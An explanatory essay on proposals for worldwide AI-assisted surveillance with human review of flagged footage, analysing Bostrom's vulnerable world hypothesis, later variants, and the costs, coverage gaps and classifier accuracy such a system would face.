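# Worldwide AI surveillance with human review of flagged footage: the proposals and how they could fail

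## What is proposed, and why

Worldwide AI surveillance with human review is a hypothetical system for preventing individuals from causing mass destruction. Software would analyse live video and audio of every person on Earth, and human reviewers would see only the parts it flagged as suspicious. If a reviewer agreed, the authorities would step in before the attack. The idea comes from writing on catastrophic risk, and its best-known version is a one-paragraph vignette by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

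### The danger behind the proposal

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Nearly all the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. That is, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless policing and global governance become far stronger than they are today. Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

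Several kinds of technology could fit that description, including weapons that tempt governments to strike first. Surveillance of individuals matters most for what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and easy to use that private individuals, alone or in small groups, could cause the devastation. His main example is "easy nukes", a hypothetical in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Physics does not allow this. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make, and Bostrom attributes that difficulty to luck.

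How easy a weapon must be to make in order to count depends on how much damage one use does. A hydrogen bomb that anybody could build at the kitchen sink in an afternoon would count, even though each bomb destroys only one city, because hundreds of people would probably each use one. A pathogen that took five semi-skilled people a year to make would also count if a single release could kill billions. A small nuclear device that took the same effort might not count, since most cities would probably survive.

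Bostrom calls the people who would use such weapons the apocalyptic residual. They would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves, and their possible motives include ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which in a world of 8.2 billion people means more than 8,200. This is a guess, which he supports by observing that some fraction of people will take almost any action, however self-defeating. He also points to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect, and Al-Qaeda, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons. Those cases show that organised groups with such aims have existed, but not how many lone individuals share them. The exact share hardly matters for a weapon that kills billions in one use, because a single person could cause that harm.

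Criminal law relies heavily on the threat of punishment, which does not deter someone who is ready to die or does not care. Bostrom concludes that deterrence would be inadequate even if every perpetrator were certain to be caught. States fail to prevent some murders, and societies survive this because each murder does limited harm, but they would not survive a similar failure rate with city-destroying weapons.

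Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only about 5 or 10 per cent, so making people less destructive would help less than one might expect. Nobody knows how many people from the residual a given black ball would require. It could be one, or perhaps hundreds or thousands, with each order of magnitude about equally likely. Halving the residual shrinks it by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. That removes about a tenth of the dangerous cases if the possible requirement spans three orders of magnitude, and about a twentieth if it spans six.

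Bostrom also finds the other standard measures inadequate. Secrecy fails because other scientists will rediscover the dangerous fact. Controlling materials works for plutonium but would not work if a weapon needed only glass, metal and batteries. The remaining option is to catch people while they are still preparing, and he calls the capacity to do this preventive policing. Every country would need it, because if one malicious release could start a pandemic that kills billions, a single country unable to stop it would leave all the others exposed.

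### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes what very intensive preventive policing might look like and calls it a "High-tech Panopticon." The name recalls Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century plan for a prison in which a guard could observe any inmate at any moment.

In the vignette, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, a device with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag encrypts its video and audio and uploads them continuously to the cloud, where algorithms classify the wearer's activities, hand movements, nearby objects and other situational cues in real time. People may take the tag off only in places that have adequate sensors of their own, which include most indoor spaces and motor vehicles. The authorities would not need to break encryption on anyone's computer, because the cameras would capture what people type and what appears on their screens.

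Presumably, no human would ever see most of this footage. When the software detects suspicious activity, it relays the feed to one of several "patriot monitoring stations", vast office complexes staffed day and night. There a "freedom officer" watches the feed on several screens, listens through headphones and chooses a response. The mildest is to ask the wearer, over an audio link, for an explanation or a better view. The officer can also send an inspector, a police rapid response unit or a drone. In the small fraction of cases where the wearer carries on after repeated warnings, arrest or some other penalty may follow.

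The vignette includes some protection for the people being watched. Software blurs intimate body parts, and the system can hold back faces and name tags until an investigation needs them. To prevent abuse, other software and human supervisors monitor everything the officers do.

Bostrom chose the Orwellian vocabulary to remind readers of the full range of the system's possible uses. He describes the details as illustrative. Glasses could replace the necklace, and a random panel of 100 citizens could do part of the officer's work. He expects falling prices to make the system affordable before long.

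He is more cautious about whether it would work, which he says depends on the weapon: how long an attack takes to prepare, whether a camera can see the preparations, and whether they look different from things that people should remain free to do. The vignette rests on the unstated assumption that the answers are favourable. Repeated warnings suit an attack that takes weeks to prepare much better than they suit the kitchen-sink bomb, which is ready in an afternoon. A person growing bacteria for a weapon may, for most of the process, look exactly like someone growing them for a harmless purpose.

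### Variants

In an endnote, Bostrom mentions a smaller system in which only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" would have to wear the tags. He expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, and he suggests that tagging might be a less harsh substitute. A list would greatly reduce the amount of footage. But someone would have to compile it from other evidence, so it would miss a lone attacker who had never attracted attention. The case for watching the entire population rests largely on the risk of such an attacker.

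Another of Bostrom's options is for states to build the capacity for universal surveillance in advance but leave it mostly idle until a threat appears. A reliable system would take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days between publication and first use. He concedes that a system on standby would already carry some of the dangers of one in use.

In *Is some kind of minimally-invasive mass surveillance required for catastrophic risk prevention?* (2020), posted on an online forum for comment, Chris Leong suggested that surveillance of everyone could be limited to threats above a certain scale. Like Bostrom, Leong argued that superweapons will spread from states to small groups, and that once enough groups have them, somebody will use one. He thought education could not prevent this without turning into brainwashing, but surveillance might. With good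 enough technology, he added, people might have access to the information only when the system detects a threat of that scale.

One respondent, an information science student posting as evelynciara, doubted that the limit would hold, since governments would press to include conventional terrorism and then more. The student preferred targeted record-keeping. The United States requires gun dealers to keep sales records for at least 20 years, and a similar rule could cover companies that sell the tools of synthetic biology. Another participant replied that such limited systems work fairly well for guns but would probably fail once one person could kill tens of thousands or millions.

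Leong's restriction applies to what people see. The recording and automated analysis stay as extensive as in Bostrom's version, because software has to examine footage of a minor offence before it can ignore the offence. So whether the word "minimally" is accurate depends on how well the software separates enormous threats from small ones.

Ben Garfinkel (2018) made that dependence explicit in a talk at an effective altruism conference. He described a police officer who wants to know whether a bag holds a bomb. The officer can open the bag and see everything in it, some of which may be private, or leave it shut and learn nothing. With a bomb-sniffing dog, the officer opens the bag only if the dog barks. If the dog were perfectly accurate, the officer would learn only whether there is a bomb. Garfinkel proposed that software could play the same part in surveillance, as a screen between the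 data and the people who might otherwise look at it.

He saw other advantages in automation. An auditor can inspect one program more easily than the conduct of many separate analysts. Engineers can measure the accuracy of a facial recognition system, so the public can debate what rate of false positives is too high, whereas nobody knows how often an individual officer's suspicions prove correct. Software is also unlikely to spy on a former partner, which staff at the US National Security Agency apparently did often enough to have a slang word for it ("LoveInt"). Garfinkel acknowledged that the dog in his analogy protects privacy only to the extent that it is accurate, because a false alarm still leads to a search of the bag.

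Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls Bostrom's answer an extreme solution, suspects that there are other ways out, and doubts whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. He still sketches his own variant, "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect and suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as those people have now. By "provable" he mostly means very strong guarantees rather than mathematical proof. He sets a goal for designers and leaves the design to later work.

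Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, has also made a case for a similar system, on quite different grounds. He told a meeting of financial analysts in September 2024 that AI would help to process footage from car dashboards, front doors, security systems and police body cameras. Every police officer would be under constant supervision, and AI would report any problem "to the appropriate person" (Fortune, 2025). The body cameras would never stop recording. According to Slashdot's *Ellison Declares Oracle 'All In' On AI Mass Surveillance* (2024), an officer who asked for privacy during a meal or a bathroom break would be promised only that nobody could view that footage without a subpoena. Ellison also predicted that citizens would be "on their best behavior" because of the constant recording and reporting (Fortune, 2024).

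Ellison's proposal has the same structure as Bostrom's, in which software watches and reports problems to a person. Ellison argues that surveillance deters petty crime and police misconduct. Even if he is entirely right, his argument does not extend to mass destruction, because the apocalyptic residual consists of people whom the prospect of punishment does not deter. Bostrom does expect that a system that worked as advertised would also nearly eliminate many forms of crime, so that its usefulness to ordinary policing might cover its cost.

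### What Bostrom claims

Bostrom treats the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He argues that the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and preventive policing, meaning a reason that other considerations may outweigh. He makes the strength of this reason roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He names several of these other considerations, including the help that surveillance could give to despots, but largely sets them aside as already well known and does not judge the overall balance. As first steps, he suggests partial measures such as tracking key biological materials and running background checks on staff in certain laboratories, but warns that these protect against only some scenarios.

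He goes further in the list of policy implications at the head of the paper, where he considers discoveries that would let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people with readily available materials. He writes that civilization "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to have a general capacity to deal with such discoveries. He is claiming that surveillance is necessary for this purpose, but he does not yet recommend pursuing the purpose whatever the drawbacks.

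Readers have disagreed about how much Bostrom is recommending. In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022), Maxwell Tabarrok read him as saying that even a small credence in the hypothesis requires continuous control and surveillance of everyone on Earth, and called the Panopticon Bostrom's "plan". A reader named Zach replied in the comments that Bostrom doesn't claim this. The sentence Tabarrok had quoted, which says it would be unacceptable for even one state to go without continuous surveillance, is about a biological weapon with which a single attacker could kill billions. Tabarrok conceded that his language had been a little sloppy. He added that elsewhere in the essay he had described Bostrom's reason as *pro tanto*, and he cited the policy implication about worldwide surveillance as something Bostrom does advocate. Another commenter agreed with Zach that the essay overstated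 Bostrom's support, but thought Bostrom should have been clearer because so many people had come away with the same impression.

Zach has the better argument about the wording. If the reason is stronger when the hypothesis is more probable, then a small credence gives only a weak reason, and Tabarrok's sentence has this roughly backwards. His essay makes the proposal sound harsher in other ways too. In his retelling, any sign of dangerous research or nefarious plans brings an armed police unit to imprison or kill the suspect, whereas Bostrom's officer can begin by asking for an explanation. Tabarrok also describes the aim as stopping dangerous inventions, while Bostrom wants surveillance to intercept people who would misuse them, so that research can safely continue.

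Tabarrok is right, though, that the claim that surveillance is necessary could be false, and he thinks it is. Very good vaccines, protective equipment or drugs might defeat an engineered pathogen without surveillance. Zach replied that a Type-1 vulnerability rules out such defences from the start, because a pathogen that masks could stop would not devastate civilization by default. That reply is correct, but only by definition, as Tabarrok noticed. They still disagree about whether any technology that would create such a vulnerability remains to be discovered, and neither of them can settle that.

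### Terms for judging the software

The two-stage design depends on how well the software sorts footage. A *classifier* is a model that assigns an input a score for belonging to some category. Here the input is a short window of video or audio, say one minute, and the category is preparation for an act of mass destruction. If the score is above a set *threshold*, the system sends the window to a person, and that decision is called a *flag*. The table shows the four possible outcomes, with invented numbers.

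| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 real attack preparations | 9 correct flags | 1 missed attack |
| 10,000 harmless windows | 100 false alarms | 9,900 windows that nobody reviews |

*Sensitivity* is the share of real attack preparations that the system flags, here 9 out of 10, or 90 per cent. (A preparation may span many windows and counts as flagged if at least one of them triggers a flag. The table assumes exactly one flag for each flagged preparation.) The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless windows that the system flags, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1 per cent. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct. Reviewers receive 109 flags, of which 9 are correct, so precision is about 8 per cent. A classifier can therefore flag nearly every attack preparation and very few harmless windows, and most of its flags can still be wrong. Precision depends on both the quality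 of the classifier and the *base rate*, which is how common real preparations are among everything the system examines.

The operators can lower the threshold to catch more of the real preparations, but this also flags more harmless footage. Bostrom wants states to stop attackers with extremely high reliability, which calls for a sensitivity close to 100 per cent and so favours a lower threshold. His hundred innocent people in prison for every genuine plotter correspond to a precision of 1 in 101, or just under 1 per cent, counted in people rather than windows. A supporter could accept a lower precision than that for the Panopticon, because a false alarm there does far less harm than a prison sentence and may end with an officer watching a clip and moving on. The vignette gives no figure for sensitivity, false positive rate or precision.

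## Recording and analysing everyone's feed

Bostrom expects the Panopticon to become affordable, and he supports this with one calculation. If monitoring one person cost about US$140 a year, he writes, monitoring the whole world population would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He does not break the US$140 down into devices, network, computing and staff, or estimate when costs might fall that far. It is hard to tell whether US$140 is close to the real cost.

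### Checking the US$140

The answer depends on how one measures world GDP. Economists can convert national incomes into dollars at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for a dollar buying more in poorer countries. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output in 2019 at US$88.5 trillion at market rates and US$140.6 trillion at PPP. Its projections for 2026 are US$126.3 trillion and US$222.8 trillion.

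| Year and population | Total at US$140 each | Share of GDP, market rates | Share of GDP, PPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, 7.7 billion | US$1.08 trillion | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 2026, 8.2 billion | US$1.15 trillion | 0.9% | 0.5% |

When Bostrom published the claim, it was true only by PPP. It is now true by both measures, partly because inflation has raised GDP in dollars while the US$140 has stayed fixed. Market exchange rates seem better for costing most of this system, since chips, cameras and servers sell for similar prices everywhere, though PPP suits the wages of local staff.

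### Carrying the video

Bostrom's tags upload video and audio all day. If each person's tag sent 1 megabit per second, roughly enough for one standard-definition picture with sound, it would upload 10.8 gigabytes a day. Tags for 8.2 billion people would upload about 89 exabytes (89 billion gigabytes) a day. A tag with several cameras would probably need a higher data rate.

World internet traffic in 2025 was about 8.8 zettabytes, or 24 exabytes a day, according to estimates in *Mobile broadband traffic is growing faster* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies. The tags would send 89 exabytes a day, 3.7 times as much as everything people now do online. That total is not absurd, because ordinary traffic would reach it in eight or nine years if fixed traffic kept growing by about 16 per cent a year and mobile traffic by 19 per cent, as they have since 2021.

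A bigger obstacle is that operators have built their networks mainly for downloads, which make up most traffic. Ericsson (2026), the network equipment company, reports 229 exabytes of mobile traffic a month in the third quarter of 2026, with a typical ratio of downloads to uploads of about 90 to 10. That implies roughly 23 exabytes of uploads a month, whereas the tags would upload about 2,700. Even if the tags used Wi-Fi for three-quarters of the day, the remainder would be nearly 30 times all current mobile uploads. Ericsson forecasts 582 exabytes of total monthly traffic in 2032. At the same ratio, and with the same use of Wi-Fi, the tags would still need more than ten times the upload capacity in use by then.

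Using Wi-Fi would only move the load to fixed lines. One tag would send about 324 gigabytes a month. The average fixed subscription carries 248 to 310 gigabytes a month in low- and middle-income economies and 505 in high-income ones, according to ITU. In a household of three, the tags alone would send nearly twice the high-income average.

### Paying for the analysis

Companies that sell access to AI models charge by the token, a small unit into which the model's software divides text, images or sound. Google, for example, publishes token counts for video. Its software samples one frame per second by default, according to Tech Dev Notes (2026), a log of changes to developer documentation. Google's *Media resolution* gives 70 tokens per frame for its Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models, plus 25 tokens per second of audio. Analysing one second of a person's feed therefore takes 95 tokens, and analysing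 a year takes about 3 billion.

In August 2026 Google charged US$0.30 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which it called its most cost-efficient model. At that price, an hour of footage would cost about 10 US cents, and a year of continuous footage (8,760 hours) would cost about US$900 per person. That is more than six times Bostrom's figure of US$140, which would allow 1.6 cents an hour if nothing were spent on tags, networks or officers.

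The default setting may also be too coarse. Google considers 70 tokens per frame sufficient for most action recognition but recommends 280 for reading dense text or seeing small details. Reading people's screens, as Bostrom's cameras are meant to do, would call for the higher setting. The next table gives the annual cost per person at both settings, for Flash-Lite and for the more capable Gemini 3.6 Flash, which costs US$1.50 per million tokens.

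| Model and resolution | Tokens per second | Cost per person-year | Share of 2026 world GDP, market rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite, default | 95 | US$900 | 6% |
| Flash-Lite, high | 305 | US$2,900 | 19% |
| 3.6 Flash, default | 95 | US$4,500 | 29% |
| 3.6 Flash, high | 305 | US$14,400 | 94% |

Google's documentation is inconsistent about the token count. Its *Understand and count tokens* gives 263 tokens per second of video, which would raise the lowest cost estimate to about US$2,500 even if that number already includes the sound. A test reported in *Video understanding*, documentation from APIYI, which sells access to AI models, supports the lower count. A ten-second clip used about 713 tokens, or 71 per second.

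These figures cover only the model's input. A score for each one-minute window would add little, but many models generate intermediate reasoning before they answer, and Google bills for it at the output rate. With 200 reasoning tokens per window, Flash-Lite would cost another US$260 a year. Including earlier footage would cost more, but a minute of someone stirring a liquid may mean nothing without the hour before it. If the model reconsidered the previous hour every minute, the input bill would rise about sevenfold before storage fees, even though Google charges only a tenth of the normal price for input it has already stored.

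Google charges half price for batch processing, which returns results later, and this would cut the cheapest estimate to about US$450. A delay of several hours might be tolerable for a weapon that takes months to make, but not for Bostrom's kitchen-sink bomb. A government running its own data centres would avoid Google's profit margin, but it would have to buy enough chips to process nearly 800 billion tokens every second, and an order that large could well push up chip prices.

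Prices have been falling, but unevenly. In mid-2025, Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Vertex AI* listed 258 tokens per second of video, so the present default of 70 is 73 per cent lower. APIYI found in October 2026 that Gemini 3.8 Flash used the same number of video tokens as 3.5 Flash at half the input price. But Google had charged three times as much per token of video for 3.5 Flash as for the earlier Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Newer models may do more for the money, so these list prices do not show how fast the cost of a fixed level of performance is falling. The price would have to fall by a factor of 6.4 for the default Flash-Lite estimate to reach US$140. Three halvings would be enough, so Bostrom's "soon" is a reasonable guess for computing at the lowest quality considered here.

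### Cascades and processing on the device

An operator need not run the same model on everything. In a *cascade*, a cheap detector examines all the footage and passes only part of it to a costly model. The annual cost per person is then

cost of the detector + (share of footage passed × cost of the full model).

Suppose the detector costs US$20 per person-year and passes 1 per cent of the footage to Gemini 3.6 Flash at the default resolution. The total is US$65 per person-year, compared with US$4,500 if Gemini analyses all the footage. If the detector passes 10 per cent, the total is about US$470. To stay within US$140, it could pass at most 2.7 per cent, or 38 minutes per person per day. That limit is an average, so the detector could pass far more of a microbiologist's footage than of an office worker's.

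Google's Gemini already offers something similar commercially. Its "agentic" mode picks out the parts of a recording that it needs instead of processing every second, and PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens* reports savings of up to 88 per cent. A saving of that size on the whole Flash-Lite estimate would reduce it to about US$108. Google offers the mode for tasks such as finding one moment in hours of footage, where the model can search a finished recording for something a user has specified. The saving could be much smaller on a live feed, because there is no later footage to search and the system may have no description of what the attack will look like.

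The cheap detector also limits how many attackers the system can catch, because the costly model never receives the footage that the detector discards. If the detector passes on 95 per cent of real preparations and the costly model flags 95 per cent of those it receives, the system catches only about 90 per cent overall. Lowering the detector's threshold would recover some of the missed cases but cost more. A cascade makes the system affordable to the extent that a very cheap model can identify footage that is certainly harmless.

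Running the detector on the tag itself would also reduce transmission. If the tag uploaded only 1 per cent of its footage, worldwide traffic from tags would fall from 89 exabytes a day to 0.9. Sending all of that over mobile networks would add about 27 exabytes a month, slightly more than all current mobile uploads, but operators could plausibly expand their networks to carry it.

The savings have drawbacks for Bostrom's design. Each tag would need a better chip and a battery that could run it all day. If the tag kept no recording, officers could not go back to last week's footage that had seemed harmless. Attackers would have the detector and could study it. When a new weapon came to light, the operators would have to update billions of devices, possibly within the hours or days Bostrom mentions. But most footage would never leave the tag, which fits Leong's and Garfinkel's aim of showing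 people as little of it as possible.

### Gaps in coverage

Even an affordable system would start with large gaps. ITU (2026) estimates that 2 billion people are offline. Many of them live within range of a mobile network, since at least 3G is available to 97 per cent of the world's population. But 3G is an old standard, poorly suited to carrying video from everyone in a village at once. The much faster 5G networks reach 59 per cent of the world's population, but only 4 per cent of people in low-income countries.

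Cost is also a difficulty. In the least developed countries, the median price of a basic mobile data package is 6.1 per cent of average income, three times a widely used affordability target. Mobile broadband traffic in low-income countries averages 3.4 gigabytes a month per subscription. A tag uploading continuously would send that much in about eight hours, and even the tag that uploads 1 per cent of its footage would roughly double an average subscriber's traffic. Richer countries would probably have to pay for much of the system, and they would have reason to if an attack from anywhere could reach them.

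About 246 million people, or 3 per cent of the world's population, live beyond any 3G signal. At Bostrom's guess of one per million, about 246 of them would belong to the apocalyptic residual. The number could be higher once the system was running, because a patient attacker would have good reason to move somewhere without a signal to prepare. A tag could store its footage and upload it later, but officers might then see the preparations only after the attack.

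Devices would also fail. If each tag were out of action 0.1 per cent of the time, or less than nine hours a year, 8.2 million people would be unwatched at any given moment. Nearly all of them would have a flat battery or a broken camera, but an attacker could fake either. If each tag failed once a year and the authorities investigated every outage, they would have over 22 million cases a day, in addition to any behaviour the software flagged as suspicious.

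For people to take their tags off at home, as Bostrom allows, somebody must install cameras and microphones in most homes, including bathrooms and bedrooms if people are to undress there without a tag. One set of sensors could cover a whole family, which might save some computing, but the sensors would also have to track who is in the room and notice when someone leaves without a tag. The alternative is to require the tag everywhere indoors, but a coat or a blanket would cover its cameras.

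### States that refuse

Governments might decline to take part. Bostrom's example is a state that refuses because it values personal freedom too highly or because its constitution protects privacy. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, he argues, such a state would be a "delinquent member of the international community", however well it governed itself otherwise. He compares it to a failed state that gives pirates and terrorists a safe haven. Its own population might contain very few people willing to carry out such an attack, but attackers from elsewhere could operate from there, and the disease would spread to countries with complete surveillance.

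The argument is strongest for weapons that spread by themselves. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, an attacker who built one in the refusing state would still have to get it to a target. If the target was in a participating state, the tags and sensors there might catch the attacker after they crossed the border. The refusing state would mainly endanger its own cities. It could still hurt its neighbours, but one gap would not defeat the whole system.

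Bostrom also allows such states an alternative. He considers it unacceptable for a state not to adopt continuous surveillance "or whatever other mechanisms are necessary" to prevent malicious use with near-perfect reliability. A country that could achieve this by controlling laboratories and materials would meet his condition without tagging anyone. This exception helps only if the weapon depends on something a government can control.

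For the remaining cases Bostrom turns to global governance, by which he means an institution that could compel every state to do its part. He adds that, as far as the vulnerable world hypothesis is concerned, a superpower dominant enough to impose the scheme in an emergency would theoretically do as well. Neither exists today. He warns that holdouts can delay international agreements for decades, and that by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. A cheaper tag would not remove that obstacle, because the holdout in his example objects on principle.

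## What a classifier can recognise in live video and audio

Even if every state takes part and every tag works, the software must still decide, minute by minute, which footage to send to an officer. The most relevant published tests are of software that looks for fights, thefts and accidents, mostly in security camera footage. They are fairly good evidence of what such software can do with events that have been filmed many times, but much weaker evidence of whether it could recognise preparations for a kind of attack that has never happened.

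### From camera to flag

Video is a sequence of still images, or frames, and a classifier usually examines only some of them. *Privacy-Preserving Smart Surveillance with Cross-Dataset Violence Detection and Decentralized Evidence Governance* (Coşkun, Çolhak and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical violence detector. It takes 16 evenly spaced frames from a short clip and shrinks each to 224 by 224 pixels. A neural network then converts each frame into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for frames with similar content. A second network processes the 16 lists in order, so it can detect movement, and produces a probability that the clip shows violence. If the probability is above a threshold, the system saves the clip and raises an alarm.

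Sound goes through the same steps. The detector in *Low-Power, Neuromorphic, Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Persistent Machine Monitoring* (2026) scores one second of each recording, though its recordings are of machines, not people. According to *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* (Borodin, Kondrashov and colleagues, 2026), many systems that combine sound with pictures give each a fixed weight, which works badly when the important evidence is sometimes visible and sometimes only audible.

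Developers have three main ways to tell the software what counts as suspicious.

To train a classifier to recognise named actions, developers collect clips labelled, for example, "fight" or "no fight", and adjust the network until its scores match the labels. Marking the exact frames in which a crime occurs is slow, so many developers label only the whole video. They then train the network to give the top-scoring segments of abnormal videos higher scores than the top-scoring segments of normal ones. Borodin and colleagues point out that a model trained this way tends to rely on the most conspicuous patterns and on background details that happen to accompany crimes in the training videos.

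**Anomaly detectors trained on normal behaviour** need no examples of crimes. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (Rashidi, 2026) uses a simple version that stores the embeddings of many normal frames. The lower a new frame's average similarity to the five most similar stored frames, the higher its anomaly score. More elaborate detectors predict the next frame and treat a large error as a sign of something unusual.

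**Vision-language models** accept both images and text, so an operator can describe in writing what to look for. In *MoG-VLM* (2026), one model generates captions for frames from each short window, and a language model uses the captions to rate how abnormal the events seem. *Real-Time Video Anomaly Detection Using YOLO Pose Estimation and CLIP-Based Semantic Scoring* (2026) describes a simpler system, which compares the image of each person with four written prompts. Its developers ran it on five live camera feeds near the lifts of a university building in Bangkok. To adapt it to another place, they need only rewrite the prompts. Being able to do this would also help Bostrom's operators when somebody discovers a new weapon, if they knew what to describe.

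### Scores on the standard tests

UCF-Crime, the most widely used benchmark, has 1,900 surveillance videos covering 13 kinds of incident, such as abuse, fighting and burglary. XD-Violence has 4,754 videos from films, websites and surveillance cameras. They total 128 and 217 hours respectively, according to *Enhancing Weakly Supervised Multimodal Video Anomaly Detection through Text Guidance* (2026). Researchers set aside 290 UCF-Crime videos and 800 XD-Violence videos for testing.

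The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal frame gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Rethinking Metrics and Benchmarks of Video Anomaly Detection* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten leading models. With the original labels, the ten scored between 0.82 and 0.94 on UCF-Crime. Seven of them scored 0.85 to 0.96 on XD-Violence, and five scored 0.85 to 0.88 on MSAD, a newer dataset.

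Those high AUCs average performance over every possible threshold, including thresholds that would flag half of all harmless footage, but an operator has to choose one. Suppose the scores of harmless and dangerous one-minute windows follow two bell curves of equal width. A classifier with an AUC of 0.90, set to catch 90 per cent of the dangerous windows, then flags about 30 per cent of the harmless ones, or roughly 430 of the 1,440 windows in each person's day. A classifier with an AUC of 0.99 would still flag about 32 harmless windows a day.

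Average precision, which is precision averaged over different levels of sensitivity, shows more of the problem. On UCF-Crime, the ten models' average precision ranged from 0.22 to 0.48. One model, PEL, had an AUC of 0.89 but an average precision of 0.31, so on average about seven in ten of the frames it flagged were normal. About one in 13 frames in that test is abnormal. Average precision is much higher on XD-Violence, up to 0.89, but nearly a quarter of its test frames are abnormal. Real attack preparations would be far rarer than one frame in 13, so precision would be much lower still.

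Some of the apparent errors come from the labels. Liu and colleagues asked new annotators to mark where each incident began and ended, and found that they often disagreed, especially about the end. When the results were averaged over several sets of labels, one model's average precision on UCF-Crime rose from 0.25 to 0.49. The software may be somewhat better than its official scores indicate.

Vision-language models are now competitive with models trained specifically for these tests. *Context-structured Video Anomaly Detection with Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a system that was not trained on UCF-Crime but beat a trained model with an AUC of 0.913. However, both gave one score to each whole video, and nearly half of the test videos contain a crime, so the task was easier than finding a crime within hours of ordinary footage.

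Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, set a task closer to what the Panopticon would need. They cut surveillance videos from two test sets, ShanghaiTech and CHAD, into clips of one to three seconds and asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to label each one normal or abnormal. When the prompt defined abnormal behaviour only in general terms, the model never caught more than 18 per cent of the abnormal clips, although nearly all the clips it flagged were abnormal. The best prompts listed the kinds of event to look for. With them, the model caught 53 per cent of the abnormal clips from ShanghaiTech and 34 per cent of those from CHAD. On ShanghaiTech, 81 per cent of the clips it flagged were abnormal.

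This model is older than the Gemini models priced in the previous section, and newer ones may well do better. But Gemini missed events most often when they were described in general terms rather than named, and the operators of Bostrom's system would often be able to give only a general description of what they were looking for.

Fights are easier to recognise. In *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video*, Benschop, Meo and colleagues (2025) tested four small vision-language models on RWF-2000, a collection of clips, half of which show fights. Each model described a clip in words, and a separate text classifier chose the label that best followed from the description. Accuracy ranged from 82 to 86 per cent, and false positive rates from 8.5 to 24.5 per cent. These figures imply that the models caught roughly 75 to 93 per cent of the fights, and that the model with the fewest false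 alarms missed the most fights.

Blurring faces before the analysis lowered the accuracy of all four models by 2 to 5 percentage points and raised their false positive rates. Bostrom's system would therefore work better if it analysed the original footage and hid faces only from the officers.

### New cameras and new places

Most scores come from testing a detector on videos from the same collection it was trained on. Several researchers have tested detectors on footage from elsewhere. Coşkun and colleagues trained violence detectors on one collection and tested them on two others. Rashidi did the same with anomaly detectors, using four collections of footage from walkways and campuses, where "abnormal" means things like a bicycle on a footpath. *AnyAnomaly* (2025) reports results for earlier anomaly detectors, including Jigsaw. *VQ-VAD* (2026) tests a detector that reduces people to moving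 skeletons and ignores the background.

| Test | Measure | Familiar collection | New collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coşkun and colleagues, trained on SCVD | Accuracy | 99% | 63–70% |
| Rashidi, average of all tests | AUC | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Jigsaw, in *AnyAnomaly* | AUC | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| *VQ-VAD*, on ShanghaiTech | AUC | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| *VQ-VAD*, on HuVAD | AUC | 0.65 | 0.57 |

Rashidi's detectors did no better than guessing on new footage. To catch 90 per cent of abnormal frames, they produced about 32,000 false alarms an hour (90 per cent of frames), compared with about 26,000 (73 per cent) on familiar footage. The percentages are more informative than the totals because he counts every frame as a separate alarm, at ten frames per second, whereas a real system would merge consecutive ones. His detectors are also deliberately simple. But *Structured Evidence Selection for Weakly Supervised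 Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports an AUC of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance, for a more elaborate model trained on ShanghaiTech and tested on UCF-Crime, and the same score with the datasets reversed. The other models it compared did worse.

A supporter of the Panopticon might reasonably reply that every tag could carry the same camera, and that the operators could train the software on footage from every country, so very little would be new to it. Coşkun and colleagues found some support for this when they trained a detector on all three of their collections. It correctly classified 93.5 per cent of unseen clips from those collections, though only 83 per cent of those from RWF-2000. Vision-language models may also work better on unfamiliar footage, because they have not been trained on what is normal in one particular place. The text-based method in *AnyAnomaly* reached an AUC of 0.80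 on ShanghaiTech without training on it.

A model can learn the wrong thing from its training footage, such as where the footage was filmed, and more footage would not by itself prevent this. Liu and colleagues trained PEL on ShanghaiTech videos in which some places had only normal events and other places had only abnormal ones. In places that were not in the training videos, its AUC was 0.95. When they tested it on abnormal events in the "normal" places and normal events in the "abnormal" places, the AUC fell to 0.16, much worse than guessing, because the model had learned to recognise the places.

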